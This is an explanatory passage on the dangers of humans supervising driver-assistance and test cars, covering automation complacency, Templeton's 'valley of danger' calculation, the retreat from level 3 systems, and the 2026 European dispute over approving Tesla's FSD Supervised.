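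$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{s}{c}\right) = -1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2}$$

Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s, so the time to collision is 3 seconds. The driver brakes at 2 m/s² and stops closing with 5 metres to spare, but the time to collision keeps falling for almost three seconds, to 2.2 seconds, before it rises. Takeovers also tend to happen when a situation is already getting worse, and nobody knows what the assistance would have done if the driver had waited.

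Some cases were dangerous, though. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 critical takeovers and found that the car had been closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead in 323 of them. In 40% of those, the time to collision was below 2 seconds after the takeover. Because the review covers only takeovers, it leaves out drivers who never noticed that they had to intervene.

### Why better automation can make supervision worse

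Drivers of level 2 cars and the *safety drivers* who supervise test cars have to notice the automation's mistakes themselves. They have good reason to watch a car that makes a mistake every few miles. But if it makes only one a year, they can look away hundreds of times without harm and come to believe that looking away is safe. Psychologists call this *automation complacency*.

The technology writer Brad Templeton (2018), in *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, argued that supervised testing can be acceptable all the same, because an accident requires two failures. The car has to make a dangerous mistake, and the person has to miss it. He considers these "reasonably independent events". If the car needs help once every $N$ miles and the supervisor misses a share $q$ of those occasions, the distance between missed mistakes is

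$$D = \frac{N}{q}$$

Templeton estimates that human drivers have about one police-reported accident every 500,000 miles. Uber's test cars reportedly needed help every 13 miles. If every missed mistake caused such an accident, Uber's safety drivers could miss only one mistake in 38,000 and still match that rate. Google's cars reportedly once needed help every 80,000 miles, so their safety drivers could miss one in six.

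Templeton recognises that $q$ grows as $N$ grows. The invented figures in the table show how a better car can make the car and driver together more dangerous.

| The car needs help every | The supervisor misses | Distance between missed mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million miles |
| 10,000 miles | 1 in 50 | 500,000 miles |
| 1 million miles | 1 in 2 | 2 million miles |

The middle car is a hundred times better than the first, but its supervisor misses twice as many mistakes. Templeton calls this range of reliability a possible "valley of danger". Ordinary cruise control falls below the range and is safe because the driver has to intervene so often, while a nearly perfect car falls above it and is safe because safety hardly depends on the driver.

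The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the car's mistakes and the supervisor's are independent. Templeton suggests that complicated traffic may cause the car to make mistakes while making the person more careful, which would help the person catch them. But low sun can blind a camera and a person at the same moment. If a supervisor misses one mistake in 1,000 in good light and one in ten in glare, and the car makes most of its mistakes in glare, the supervisor will miss close to one in ten overall. Multiplying the car's average mistake rate by the supervisor's average miss rate would make the pair look many times safer than they are.

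Test companies can improve $q$. Templeton recommends putting two people in the car, measuring how often they miss things, and monitoring where the driver looks. A second person can watch the road during short breaks and makes the work less dull. He is less sure about extra collision alarms, because a driver may look away, expecting the alarm to warn them.

He wrote soon after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had apparently been watching video on Hulu, according to an Engadget report that a reader linked below the essay.

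### The objection that people can't react in time

DeKort, who objects to supervised testing on public roads, wrote in the comments on *Safety Drivers for Robocars* that someone who has lost awareness of the situation needs 5 to 45 seconds to regain it. A car at 130 km/h covers 180 metres in 5 seconds and 1.6 km in 45. He would therefore avoid handovers almost entirely and do at least 99.99% of the testing in simulators.

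Templeton agreed that handovers are risky, but he thought simulators and silent recording were not enough on their own, partly because simulators reproduce sensors poorly. He believed that nobody would trust a driverless car without a good record on real roads, and that someone has to supervise the car while it builds that record.

DeKort's figures apply to a person who has stopped following the traffic, whereas a safety driver's job is to keep following it. The two men disagree less about reaction times than about whether anyone can stay attentive for a whole shift. A paid crew of two, with a camera monitoring their eyes, might manage it, but that doesn't justify relying on a customer driving home alone after work to do the same.

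Customers nevertheless do much the same job when they use level 2 systems that are still under development. *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021) calls this the "Level 2 loophole" because a company can describe a test vehicle as driver assistance and avoid the oversight that applies to testing. It proposes regulating such vehicles under SAE J3018, a standard for operating test cars safely.

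Kyle Shanahan, the head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving for years before he crashed in 2026, according to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*. He bent down for his phone, wrongly believing that the system was on, and his car veered into oncoming traffic. He broke several bones and took full responsibility. His long experience of the system driving well had made him comfortable looking away from the road.

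Guy Mangiamele, whose company AMCI Testing evaluates new car technology, told the New York Times that such a system might go 500 or 1,000 miles before making a mistake. Someone who drives 30 miles a day covers 1,000 miles in about a month. Carscoops also reports that a 72-year-old owner who sees poorly at night said her Tesla had kept her from hitting a pedestrian. But a driver who relies on the car because she can't see well will also have trouble noticing its mistakes.

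### Carmakers retreat from level 3

Level 3 was supposed to relieve people of this constant watching, but by 2026 the German carmakers that had introduced it were giving it up. S&P Global reported in April that BMW was dropping its level 3 system from that year's updated 7 Series. S&P Global also expected Mercedes-Benz to drop Drive Pilot from its updated S-Class and EQS. Stellantis had shelved its level 3 programme in 2025.

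The reasons were mainly commercial. The equipment cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000, and for years it worked only in good weather on approved German motorways, at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes-Benz later raised its limit to 95 km/h. The manufacturer is also liable while a level 3 system is driving. Joachim Post, BMW's head of development, said in March 2026 that demand wasn't yet high enough to make level 3 profitable, but that BMW would return to it if that changed.

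The same companies are now selling more capable level 2 systems. BMW's system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways at up to 130 km/h and confirm a lane change with a glance. It costs far less than the level 3 system did, works in more places and leaves the driver responsible. S&P Global expects these systems to spread much faster than level 3 until 2030.

A customer who could read at 60 km/h with the older system now has to supervise the newer one at up to 130.

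### The dispute over Tesla's system in Europe

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is the most contested system of this kind in Europe. On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave it a provisional *type approval*, the permission a vehicle or component needs before sale in the EU. RDW used Article 39, an exemption for new technology that existing rules don't fully cover. Eleven other countries had recognised the approval by late November, according to SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026). A committee of national experts could vote on 15 December on whether to extend it to the whole EU.

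RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of assessment, with over 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads. RDW also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe against data from recent Teslas without it, and its own experts checked Tesla's statistics. RDW now requires monthly safety reports instead of annual ones. According to RDW, sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take the wheel.

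RDW relies heavily on this monitoring. In April it said the monitoring made the system safer than other driver assistance, but in a later explanation it said "at least as safe". By June nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands without what RDW calls "any relevant incidents".

Tesla reported a similar distance, 23.6 million kilometres between 10 April and 5 June, with no collisions on motorways and three on smaller roads, according to Stockopedia's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*. This is a good start, but we can't conclude much about deaths from it. At the American rate from the earlier 275-million-mile calculation, human drivers would cause about 0.16 deaths over that distance, so zero deaths were likely in any case. The three collisions are also hard to judge without knowing how many similar drivers would have had unaided.

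Six days after RDW approved Tesla's FSD Supervised, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) sent it a letter, *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). ETSC asked RDW to publish proof that the system provides a safety benefit beyond that of the already compulsory emergency braking and lane-keeping systems. It also asked how driving hands-free affects reaction times, what the monitoring does when a driver is holding a phone, and how RDW had assessed overreliance after weeks or months of use. These are the right questions, because a handheld device was one of the largest causes of delay in the takeover experiments, and a test driver who expects trouble can't show how an owner will behave after half a year.

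Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity* reports that in September ETSC asked governments to reject only two speed-related functions. By December ETSC was asking them not to approve the system at all. It argues that RDW's criteria and results remain secret, that the committee meets behind closed doors, and that people find it hard to supervise a capable machine for long. It wants drivers to be required to keep their hands on the wheel whenever a level 2 system is steering, as they are in Italy.

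ETSC's clearest legal argument concerns the speed function. Regulation 171 forbids a setting that lets the car exceed the limit it has detected. Tesla's system let drivers choose up to 50% over the limit, or 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. On 3 November Tesla cut this to 10%, made the setting reset at every start, and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Later that month it added earlier attention warnings and required hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. ETSC replies that 10% over the limit still breaks the rule.

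Its evidence about safety is more mixed. It cites American investigations, including one into nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. RDW says the European software differs, so those crashes may not be a reliable guide to the European version. A Belgian road safety group tested that version in 30 km/h zones in Brussels in July and found that it exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 stretches, sometimes because it had the wrong limit. The test is direct evidence of a fault, but it doesn't show how often owners fail to correct it.

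Approval needs at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population. Germany has said it will vote in favour, while France won't authorise the system as it stands, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*. The agenda lists only a "possible vote". A rejection would require the Netherlands to withdraw its approval within six months. If the countries approve the system, the European Commission will have to seek changes to Regulation 171 to accommodate it. ETSC knows of no Article 39 request that the committee has turned down.
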